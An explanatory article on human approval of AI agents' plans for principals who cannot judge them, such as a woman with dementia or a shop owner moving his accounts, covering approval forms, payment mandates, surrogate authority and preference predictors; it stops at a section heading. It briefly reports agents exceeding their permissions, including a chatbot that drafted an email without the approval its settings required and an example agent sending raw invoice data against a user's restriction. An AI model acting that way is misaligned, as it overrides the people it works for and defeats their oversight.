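# Human approval of AI agents' plans on behalf of people who cannot review them

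## What plan approval means when the principal cannot judge the plan

Plan approval is a safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on people's behalf. Before starting a task, the system lists the steps it intends to take, and a human approves or rejects them. If the system later proposes a change, a human decides again. Customers have long dealt with builders this way. They accept a quotation, and they expect a call if the builder finds rot under the floor. The safeguard is easiest to justify when the person reading the plan can tell whether it is good. Some people cannot, either because they have dementia or another cognitive impairment or because they do not know the subject.

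An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools that change things in the world, such as a bank's payment service or a booking site. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) makes a similar distinction and says agents carry more risk because their errors pass into records and later decisions. The definition in the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* includes the ability to adapt to changing inputs and contexts. This makes agents useful for long tasks, but it also means they may depart from their original plans.

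The principal is the person for whom the agent acts. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), an agent's authority derives ultimately from its principal and belongs to the relationship between them, not to the agent's internal state. So no inspection of the software can settle whether an agent may spend someone's money. The answer depends on who gave permission and whether that person was able to give it. (American lawyers also use the word "agent" for a human who holds a power of attorney. Here such a person is an attorney.)

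Before acting, an agent writes a plan, which sets out the steps it intends to take and the results it expects. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose plans are lists of plain-language instructions. Plans written as computer programs would have been more flexible but harder for users to understand.

### The approval cycle

The safeguard runs in five steps, and existing products and prototypes already implement parts of it.

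1. The agent proposes a plan. It often has to look around first. In the plan mode of Claude Code, a programming agent, the model reads files and runs exploratory commands but does not edit the user's source code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests making this stage explicit, with permission for limited exploration before anyone approves the task itself.

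2. A human sees the plan. Users of Magentic-UI can edit the list of steps directly or change it by sending a message. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Its approval card shows the samples that the agent may touch, the aim, the method and the number of injections it may use.

3. A human decides. A decision that lets the plan proceed is a sign-off, and the human who gives or refuses it is the approver. The laboratory agent can submit nothing to the instrument until someone clicks Approve. A refusal leaves the plan as a draft, which the agent can revise and submit again. In Claude Code, a user who accepts a plan also chooses how much supervision follows: the user can review each edit, or let the agent continue while a second model screens its actions.

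4. The agent acts, while a person or a program compares its actions with the plan. The laboratory software checks every submission against the approved limits and asks the human nothing further. Magentic-UI shows a progress bar over the steps and lets the user pause the work, which leaves much of the comparison to whoever is watching.

5. Material deviations return for a decision. A deviation is any difference between the approved plan and what the agent does or now proposes to do. (*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated tasks, has the category "execution deviation" for an agent that departs from a plan it had established with the user.) A deviation is material if it is large enough, under a stated rule, to need a new human decision. That second sign-off is renewed approval.

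The fifth step exists because nobody can write a complete plan in advance. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that new sub-goals emerge and outside conditions change during a task, so the agent has to replan. A single approval at the start fits such work badly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-day exercise with thirty experts, gives the example of an agent that sends a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant keeps the address, and the user cannot undo that disclosure if the agent checks back only after booking the second.

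Jenkins and colleagues expect asking for approval at every step to fail as cookie banners have, by teaching people to click without reading. They mention asking only when the agent leaves its expected path as an alternative, but regard the threshold for asking as an open question. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* contains one candidate rule: a new action needs no new approval if it stays within the scope of the decision the user already approved, while any expansion of access requires a separate request. Applying this rule depends on how clearly the scope is defined. Mozannar and colleagues had the same difficulty deciding when their agent should ask. They instructed it to interrupt the user as little as possible, but had no reliable signal of when an interruption was right.

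Standing approval, which is permission given once for a defined class of plans or actions within stated limits, reduces the number of requests. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent may deliver a routine reminder that the care plan already allows. The agent must get a named person's approval before it shares a summary or starts a professional review, and it has no means of altering medication.

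### Incapacity and lack of expertise

Two kinds of principal cannot judge a plan, and the law treats them very differently. An incapacitated principal cannot understand, weigh or communicate a particular decision when it must be made. A non-expert principal has full capacity but lacks the knowledge to tell a good plan from a bad one in the relevant domain.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the legal test of incapacity in England and Wales. People are unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* tie the test to a particular matter at a particular time, so a person may lack capacity for one decision and have it for another, or lose it and regain it. They also require that the inability be caused by an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance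 in its functioning. A person who knows nothing about bookkeeping therefore does not lack capacity for that reason alone.

A diagnosis also does not establish whether a person can judge a plan. *Let Us Talk Money*, a systematic review of how people with neurodegenerative diseases handle money, includes a Hong Kong study in which geriatric psychiatrists applied the criteria of the English Act. They judged 53.3% of 90 people with mild Alzheimer's disease competent to make everyday financial decisions such as paying bills. Capacity also depends on how complex the decision is. According to Pope's *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, a guide for American clinicians, a patient with fairly severe cognitive deficits may be able to make a simple health care decision but not to decide about joining a clinical trial. Delirium or medication can also change a person's capacity before a single plan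 is finished.

"Incapacitated principal" thus describes a person facing a particular decision at a particular time, and it may be wrong an hour later or for the next decision. Medda and Gong warn against software that treats dementia as a permanent and general loss of agency. The component of their system that checks approvals consults a record of the person's capacity and wishes, but a human has to determine capacity and keep the record current.

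### Ruth and Sam

Two invented cases make the difference concrete. Ruth lives in England and has moderate dementia. An agent pays her bills and books her care. Her daughter holds a power of attorney over Ruth's finances, which Ruth could grant only while she still had capacity, as Which?'s *Banking with dementia* explains. For the coming month the agent proposes to:

1. list the gas, water and telephone bills that have arrived, with their due dates;
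2. pay each bill from Ruth's current account if it is under £200;
3. book three morning visits a week for four weeks from her usual care agency, at £28 an hour, with the carer she knows;
4. put the visits in her calendar and set a reminder for each;
5. send her daughter a list of the payments and bookings.

The agent pays the bills and then finds that the usual care agency has nobody free on two of the three mornings. It proposes hiring another company for those two mornings, at £36 an hour with a deposit and a twelve-week minimum contract.

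Sam owns a shop. He has no impairment and runs the business well, but his accountant set up the books years ago and has since retired. His agent is to move the accounts to new software that he does not understand. It proposes to:

1. export three years of sales, purchases and supplier balances from the old program and keep a copy;
2. match each category and tax code in the old accounts to one in the new software;
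3. import the records;
4. connect the new software to the shop's bank account and card reader;
5. compare the last three months' totals in the two systems and report any difference;
6. cancel the subscription to the old program.

During the import, the new software rejects 240 purchases because their tax codes have no match. The agent proposes to give all of them the default code so the import can finish. The totals in step five could still agree even if this change made the shop's next tax return wrong.

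Most adults would see at once that Ruth's new care contract deserves thought. Sam's deviation looks like housekeeping.

### Why ordinary confirmation fails

Human control usually means prompting whoever is using the tool for approval. Wang and colleagues found approval of individual operations in 15 of the 21 agent products they analysed as of April 2026. Such a prompt works well if the user is also the principal and can judge the action competently. Wang and colleagues observe that judging even the deletion of temporary files requires knowledge of the project and how its owner works.

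Principals normally have less information than those who act for them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this point from economics to AI agents, which are likely to have information their principals lack. Disclosure narrows the gap for a principal who can use what the agent discloses, but Ruth and Sam cannot, for different reasons. Jenkins and colleagues write that effective oversight requires the person responsible to have the power to intervene, enough access to the situation to understand it, the authority to act, and procedures for escalation and remedy. A confirmation button gives that person the power to intervene, but relying on it for oversight presumes that they already have the access and the authority.

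Suppose the agent asks Ruth to confirm the twelve-week contract on a day when she cannot weigh what it commits her to. If she presses the button, the log will record the user's approval, even though nobody has made the decision. In health care, Pope writes, accepting the decision of a patient without capacity is unethical and risks civil liability. In England, however, a contract made by a person who lacks capacity is in general voidable, meaning it can later be set aside, if the other party knew of the incapacity or counts in law as having known, according to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*. Necessary goods and services are an exception. A milkman who keeps delivering to a customer with progressive dementia can expect payment, while a roofer who fits a completely unnecessary new roof cannot recover his charges. Ruth's gas bill is similar to the milk, but the care contract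 is harder to classify. A care company that deals only with her agent may never learn that she has dementia, in which case Ruth could remain bound by a decision she was unable to make.

A clearer explanation may be enough on some days, and the Act requires that Ruth receive one in a form suited to her before anyone treats her as unable to understand. If she still cannot decide, someone with authority must decide for her. Medda and Gong note that being a relative or being available does not give someone that authority. Wanting to make the final decision, as several caregivers did in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), does not give it either. But an agent that sends every question to Ruth's daughter takes away choices Ruth can still make, such as whether a visit should come before or after breakfast.

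Sam's confirmation has none of these legal defects, because the shop and the decision are his. It fails as a safeguard because he would probably approve a bad plan just as readily. Mozannar and colleagues expect planning together to help partly because users bring their own knowledge, such as which website officially sells a particular charger. Sam has some knowledge of this kind and might notice that the export leaves out a supplier, but he would not notice that a default tax code is wrong for imported goods. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among the open questions for agents that treat the user as an approver. For Sam, a meaningless approval may be worse than none if it leaves him answerable for an error he could not have seen.

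The remedies therefore differ. Ruth may need another person to decide for her. Sam needs better information or an adviser, and giving his decision to someone else without his agreement would take away a right he still has. Ruth's case may also require both remedies. Her daughter may have authority over the money but not know whether twelve weeks is a normal minimum for a care contract, and she would then need the same help as Sam.

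Relying on plan approval in such cases raises three questions. The first is whether approval protects people like Ruth and Sam at all. That depends on whether the approver has the authority to decide and on the detection rate, the share of bad plans that an approver recognises as bad. The second is when approval must be renewed, including whether the new care company and the default tax code are material deviations, and under what rule. The third is whether agents change their plans so often that renewed approval becomes unworkable, because work stalls while waiting for an answer or because approvers stop reading what they approve.

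## What the agent submits for approval

The unit of approval can be a goal, a plan, an action or a consequence. For the coming month, Ruth's daughter could tell the agent to look after the bills and care visits, and leave the details to it. She could approve the five-step plan, or confirm each payment and booking as it comes up. The agent could also show her what a request would lead to, such as a contract that Ruth cannot leave for twelve weeks, and ask whether she accepts that.

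| Unit | What Ruth's daughter sees | What stays undecided | Decisions in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Pay Ruth's bills and arrange her care" | Companies, prices, and who learns what about Ruth | One |
| Plan | Five steps, a £200 limit on each bill and a rate of £28 an hour | The exact amounts and times, and what happens if a step fails | One, plus one for each material deviation |
| Action | One payment, booking or message | Whether the actions make sense together | About 40 |
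| Consequence | What a pending action would bring about, given what the agent has already done | The actions still to come | One for each action with serious effects |

The figure of 40 assumes a prompt for each of three payments, twelve bookings, twelve calendar entries, twelve reminders and one message to her daughter.

When a person approves only a goal, the agent chooses the plan, and that choice determines how much access it needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* compares two ways of writing a report. One agent processes a few approved records on the user's own computer, while another fetches a larger set and sends it to an outside analysis service. Both reports may be good enough, but the second plan discloses far more data. The paper proposes that the agent look for a plan that achieves the goal well enough using only the permissions already granted. If no such plan exists,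 the agent can request a specific extension of its permissions, offer a smaller result or ask for clarification.

A person who sees only one plan can miss that there is a less intrusive way to do the task. The plan may need every permission it lists, even though a different plan could do the same task with fewer. An approval request should therefore mention any less intrusive alternative.

### What current products ask

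Most products have users approve single actions, usually one command or one call to an outside service, according to a review of approval prompts by Wang and colleagues. In Claude Code, a request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. Wang and colleagues name two designs that present a whole plan for approval: ACE, a research system, and Devin, a commercial programming agent that also requests approval of the finished code.

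The answers users can give vary more than the questions agents ask. ChatGPT's Actions feature lets the user allow or deny. The most common design adds an option to remember the answer, which turns one decision into a standing approval. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit an action's details before approving it, and Devin accepts comments on its plans. Editing would let Ruth's daughter lower the £200 limit without rejecting the whole month's plan.

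Users often see little information when an agent requests approval. Some prompts contain only a request to allow an action, with no context. Many show the raw command, which Wang and colleagues think technical users can judge but others typically cannot. The most detailed displays, such as plans and before-and-after comparisons of a file, come with the rarest kinds of request. The survey relied on public documentation, and one researcher coded most of the material while a second spot-checked it.

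Wang and colleagues recorded that Claude Code prompted the user before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions now normally start in auto mode, in which a second model screens actions in the user's place. Users can still select plan review, which lets them approve the plan, send it back with instructions or rewrite it in a text editor. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar choice in another coding product, where the default mode starts work immediately and plan mode restricts the agent to reading until the user approves.

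Anthropic is replacing a web-browsing design that is close to full plan approval. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an older side panel whose manual mode shows the user a plan with the websites the agent will visit and the approach it will take. The agent must ask before it uses another site, departs from the plan, or takes a sensitive action such as downloading a file. The newer panel, which Max and Team subscribers already have and Pro subscribers are due to receive, shows no plan. It either asks before each action or, by default, reviews actions automatically. Neither version may make purchases, so this product could not pay Ruth's bills.

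Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found few options between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could hardly see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat required approval for every action under a permission setting. They found no permission settings to change in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although they had set that tool to "Needs approval". They observed closed products at one moment, and the companies change these products often. Still, an interface can offer an approval setting without asking a human each time.

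### Permission to look first

A plan is more useful to an approver if the agent has checked the facts behind it, and checking requires some access. Under staged authorisation, the agent first gets permission only to look, then submits a plan based on what it finds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* favours this order because gathering enough information to choose a plan may require less access than carrying it out.

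In Ruth's case, her daughter could let the agent read the bills and the bank balance and ask the usual care agency which mornings it has free, but not yet pay or book anything. If the agency could answer, her daughter would learn about the two missing mornings while she was still deciding on the plan. She would then have time to consider hiring another company as one option among several. The plan would still have to change if a carer fell ill a week later.

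Sam's agent could export a copy of his records and try importing it into an empty account in the new software. The 240 rejected purchases would then show up before he approved the move. Because a trial import writes data, the agent would need more than permission to read. The approval would have to specify the test account and bar the agent from the live one.

Gathering information can also do harm. An agent that asks five care companies for prices reveals to each of them that someone at Ruth's address needs care. A request to explore should therefore list the records the agent will read, the people it will contact and what it will tell them.

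### Authorising a purchase in advance

Some purchases depend on conditions that may arise when nobody is available to approve them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard for such cases. Google introduced it with about 60 other organisations, according to VentureBeat. The user signs a digital authorisation called a mandate. In AP2's documentation, a checkout mandate authorises the purchase and a payment mandate authorises the use of a particular payment method. Either can be closed, covering one finished purchase at one price, or open, setting limits on purchases the agent has yet to find.

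A user who is present sees the final checkout and approves it. A user who expects to be absent signs open mandates that set limits on the purchase. The agent later assembles a purchase within those limits and completes the closed mandates on the user's behalf. The payment provider Worldline gives the example of an agent buying a one-way flight once its price falls below €300. Under the AP2 specification, the companies that verify a mandate receive a closed one whether or not the user is present.

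An open mandate is more specific than a goal but less specific than a plan. According to a summary by the payments company Eco, it can limit the merchants, the items, the budget, the payees, the means of payment, the amount, the dates and how often the agent may repeat the purchase. It does not fix how the agent finds something to buy. Eco also reports that the specification recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time to finish.

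These limits would only partly protect Ruth. A mandate that named her usual agency as the only care provider would stop a payment to the new company. A mandate that allowed any care company might let the deposit through if it was small enough, even if it committed her to a long contract, because Eco's list has no separate limit on contract length.

So far, AP2 is more useful as an example of how to write such permissions than as evidence of how well they work. In July 2026, Lumar, a website analysis company, classed AP2's adoption as early pilots and found no verified production use by third parties.

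### When permitted actions produce a forbidden result

An approver can check every action and still let through a result that the user has forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. To see the problem, an approver has to know where the file's contents came from and remember that the user wanted to send only summary totals.

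Quantities can add up in the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent with permission to buy one item. It passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one, and together they buy two. An agent that repeats a request after losing its connection can also buy twice, if the first request succeeded. A limit of £200 on each of Ruth's payments would not stop the agent from paying the same gas bill twice. One remedy is to reserve part of the overall limit before each purchase, so that no other agent can use it, and to keep it reserved while the outcome is unknown.

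Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that assembles this history for the approver. A recorder logs the agent's operations directly instead of relying on the agent's description of them. When the agent makes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the software keeps the origins of every input: L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ), where L is the set of a file's recorded origins. The rule is deliberately cautious, so a file made after reading the raw invoices counts as partly derived from them even if the agent copied no rows.

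Before an action with outside effects, the software works out the combined result and compares it with the user's restriction. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. The approver sees the user's original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence explaining that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind that sentence but does not see the software's classification.

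Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, assigning 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

| Interface | Forbidden requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Comprehension | Median decision time |
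|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and log in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts arranged around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the fall in forbidden approvals came with the extra information. The last two rows test whether organising approval around consequences helps, because volunteers had the same facts in different arrangements. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it remains unclear whether the arrangement itself reduces them. Volunteers decided about five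 seconds faster with the consequence screen and rated the two screens about equally demanding.

The consequence screen had no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests under each arrangement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain these cases and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

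Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests. Half of the requests were forbidden, a far higher share than Ruth's daughter is likely to see. Hossain and colleagues expect people to pay less attention when violations are rare. The analysis was also exploratory and not preregistered.

The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequence, but in practice the software has to find the consequence itself. In a separate test without human reviewers, it recognised 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. The team then let the software block violations and unknown cases while two small language models carried out tasks designed to provoke violations. Runs with a forbidden effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate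 runs.

That result depended on a complete record. When parts of it were missing, the software detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Hossain and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, letting software enforce what it can determine and sending unknown cases to a person with an explanation of what is missing.

Even a complete record of where Sam's data came from would not be enough for him. It could show which purchases received the default code, but someone who knows tax would have to explain the consequence.

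### Approving exactly what happens next

Approval must cover exactly what the agent then executes. If the approver sees a description and the software does more than it says, anything beyond the description is not approved. Hossain and colleagues apply this principle to single actions. Their screen takes the tool, file and recipient from the recorder, and the software checks again if any of these changes after the review.

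A plan needs a looser standard of exactness because it leaves some details open. The approver accepts a set of permitted effects, and every effect the agent can produce must fall within that set. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* expresses this condition as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧, where P is the approved policy and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement the policy, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects they allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms so that software can compare the two sets. Controls that block some permitted actions still meet the condition, but they also prevent useful work.

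The condition can fail even when the bank's security works correctly. Suppose Ruth's daughter approves a payment of £118 to the gas company, but the agent receives a general credential to make payments from the account. The bank will correctly accept that credential for a payment to anyone. The bank has to check the payee and amount against what she approved, or another program has to enforce them before the request reaches the bank.

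Tools can change as well. If the care agency's booking system started forwarding bookings to an advertising company, the same action would disclose more than her daughter had approved. The paper proposes keeping a description of each tool's possible effects, including what data it sends and to whom, and reassessing the permission when those effects change.

### A form for Ruth's daughter

A usable approval form should state the limits that the software will enforce, in words the approver can understand. The invented example below extends Ruth's plan. It assumes that the agent has already been allowed to read the bills, that each care visit lasts an hour, and that the agency confirms carers only when it receives a booking.

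| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay three household bills and arrange Ruth's morning care for four weeks from Monday 2 November. |
| Steps | 1. Pay the gas bill (£118), the water bill (£42) and the telephone bill (£31) from Ruth's current account. 2. Book her usual carer for Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, at the time Ruth prefers. 3. Add the visits to her calendar with reminders. 4. Send you a list of payments and bookings. |
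| Money limits | Bills: £191, with one payment to each company. Care: £336, for twelve hours at £28. Total: £527. |
| People contacted | The bank, the three companies, the usual care agency and you. The agency will receive the dates and Ruth's preferred times, and no financial information. |
| What cannot be undone | A company may take time to refund a mistaken payment. The agency charges in full for visits cancelled with less than 48 hours' notice. Nobody can recall information once the agency has it. |
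| Foreseen alternatives | If her usual carer is away, book another carer from the same agency whom Ruth has met. If nobody is free that morning, leave the visit unbooked and ask you. This approval does not cover another company, a higher rate, a deposit or a minimum term. |
| Expiry | Permission to book ends on Friday 30 October. Permission to pay ends on Friday 13 November, or sooner if the agent has paid all three bills. |

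Her daughter can approve the form, edit an entry or refuse. If she edits an entry, the software must change the limit it enforces to match.

Reading the bills first lets the agent request approval for three known amounts, instead of relying on the original rule that it could pay any bill below £200. A fourth bill would need its own approval. Booking and paying have separate expiry dates because the agent can finish the bookings within days but may need to wait for a payment date. Her daughter could shorten the form by granting wider limits, but that would leave more to the agent.

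When the usual agency has nobody free on two of the three mornings, the form stops the agent from hiring the other company, but the agent can still ask for approval. It might name the company and the deposit if it describes only the next action, whereas to explain the consequence it would state that the contract commits Ruth to 24 visits over twelve weeks at £36 each. That comes to £864 plus the deposit, and the approved limit for her care is £336 for the month.

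## Who may approve on the principal's behalf

The agent sends its request for the twelve-week care contract to Ruth's daughter, whose power of attorney covers Ruth's finances. That power lets her pay a care company from Ruth's account, but in England, deciding who helps Ruth wash and dress falls under a separate power over health and welfare. If Ruth never granted that second power, her daughter can still arrange care under a general rule in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The rule protects people who look after someone they reasonably believe lacks capacity, as long as they act in that person's best interests. A single Approve button would cover both the payment and the care, although the daughter's authority for each has a different source and different limits.

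An approval system therefore has to record what each approver may decide as well as who the approver is.

| Approver | Source of authority | Knowledge | Likely conflict of interest | If unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal with support | The principal's own right to decide | Their own wishes and habits | The supporter may steer the choice | The decision waits, unless delay would do harm |
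| Attorney chosen in advance | A document the principal signed while they had capacity | Often knows the principal well, seldom an expert | May inherit what the principal does not spend | A replacement attorney if the document names one, otherwise a court |
| Court-appointed guardian (a deputy in England) | A court order | Case records, sometimes little personal acquaintance | Fees, and too many clients | The court |
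| Family carer | Statute, custom or nothing, depending on the country | The principal's daily routine | Their own time, money and exhaustion | Another relative, if the law recognises one |
| Paid professional | A contract, a statute or an appointment | The subject | May earn money from the plan | A colleague |
| Second AI system | Settings that a human chose | The agent's records, if it can read them | May share the agent's maker and its errors | The action stops or goes to a human |

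### Where authority comes from

In the United States, a guardian makes medical decisions for a patient whom a court has declared incompetent, according to *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*. The guardian may be a stranger, and some courts require guardians to file plans. If there is no guardian, clinicians look for a surrogate, the general term for someone who decides for a patient. The patient may have named one in an advance directive, a document with instructions for future care.

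An attorney's powers also vary by country. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) notes that doctors in Singapore need not follow an attorney's instructions about resuscitation and must consider the patient's best interests themselves.

Family carers have the least certain authority. Many American states give authority by default to the spouse and then to adult children, and some do not let a friend decide, according to an interview with two geriatric specialists in I.M. Matters' *Improving care for unrepresented older adults*. Japan has no clear law on the matter. *Cross-sectional survey of surrogate decision-making in Japanese medical practice* explains that relatives and others who accompany the patient decide in practice, whether or not they are legally entitled to. Software that accepts "next of kin" as a credential would be right only in some places.

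A person with authority to approve plans may still have a conflict of interest. Teaster, Bolkan and Meyers (2020), in *Pathways to and Consequences of Surrogate Decision-Making for Older Adults*, describe oversight of surrogates as inadequate and report evidence that some commit abuse. A participant in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* spoke of a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was reluctant to find another lawyer because she feared her son would stop loving her. An approval system cannot detect a conflict like that, but it can at least stop people from approving payments to themselves.

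Paid professionals bring expertise, but some have a financial interest in the decision. A manager at the new care company could explain the twelve-week minimum to Ruth's daughter but would be the wrong person to approve it. Sam, the shop owner who is moving his accounts, could ask an independent accountant about the default tax code. He could also authorise the accountant to approve such changes, and withdraw that permission at any time.

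### Three standards for deciding

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe a widely accepted order of standards in health care ethics. Patients who have capacity decide for themselves. If they lack it, a surrogate follows the wishes they expressed earlier. If none of those wishes apply, the surrogate infers what the person would have chosen from their values and past decisions (substituted judgment). If nobody knows enough to do that, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the person most (best interests).

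The standards can lead Ruth's daughter to different decisions about the same contract. If Ruth wrote two years ago that she did not want strangers helping her wash, that expressed wish counts against the new company. If she left no such note but always avoided long contracts, substituted judgment counts against the twelve-week term. If her daughter knows neither of these things, she has to weigh the harm of two missed visits a week against a commitment of £864 plus a deposit.

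Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for putting expressed wishes above inferred ones. An expressed wish is better evidence, and it is also a decision in its own right, which even an accurate inference cannot be. They take the second reason from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

English law uses the term "best interests" more broadly. The Mental Capacity Act makes it the test for every decision on behalf of a person without capacity, but the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Surrogates also mix the standards. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate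 decisions among older adults*, surrogates agreed that they should respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

### How accurately surrogates predict preferences

Researchers usually test surrogates with hypothetical medical scenarios. The patient says which treatments they would want, and the surrogate separately predicts the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses. The accuracy figure usually cited from this research is 68%. Surrogates chosen by patients did not predict significantly better than next of kin assigned by law. In studies of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results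 between 64% and 75%.

Raw agreement can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 patient-surrogate pairs with four stroke scenarios and found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario, which offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient would have done slightly better by always answering yes.

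A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each group says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the drug scenario, pₒ is 0.96 and pₑ is about 0.951, which gives a kappa of 0.18. Across the four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

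Evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* reports that earlier conversations may not improve accuracy significantly, although they do make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Some smaller studies found a benefit. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, included in the dementia review, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. Surrogates' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Among African-American dialysis patients and their surrogates, only 35% of pairs agreed on goals for end-of-life care, and agreement had little association with the surrogates' confidence.

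Over 90% of the scenarios in the 16-study review involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Ruth's daughter may predict her mother's choice of carer better than surrogates in the review predicted treatment choices, because she sees her mother make similar choices every week, but the studies did not test this. Their results are still a reason to record what Ruth says about her care while she can still say it.

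### Software that predicts preferences

If relatives guess wrong about a third of the time, software might predict a patient's wishes better. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use a survey of many people about hypothetical treatments to estimate what a patient would want, based on characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Brian Earp and colleagues later proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

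*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 publications on these predictors, half of them commentaries. It found more arguments against using them than for, and no working prototype for clinical use. Supporters hope the predictors will judge patients' wishes more accurately than relatives do and ease some of the strain relatives feel in deciding. Critics expect the software to reproduce biases in medical data, expose private information and push families out of decisions. Some also argue that people care how others reach a decision about them, so a correct prediction could still disregard their wishes.

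Patients seem keener than doctors on patient preference predictors. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using a predictor if an accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% opposed it. German doctors in another survey expressed significant concerns. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea, but the group wanted to control how predictors were used. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Some participants feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

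Much of the disagreement depends on the role the prediction plays. Rid and Wendler considered using it as an aid to discussion, as a default that a surrogate could reject, or as a default that would stand unless someone had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. The arguments about autonomy are strongest against the last. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no guidance, but they would put at least as much effort into tools that help people record their wishes in advance.

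An agent that knows Ruth's spending history could make a modest prediction of the same kind, for example that she would pay £36 an hour rather than miss a visit. The agent should label this as a prediction in its request and show the payments it is based on. Otherwise, her daughter may mistake it for something Ruth said.

### What older adults and carers want from an agent

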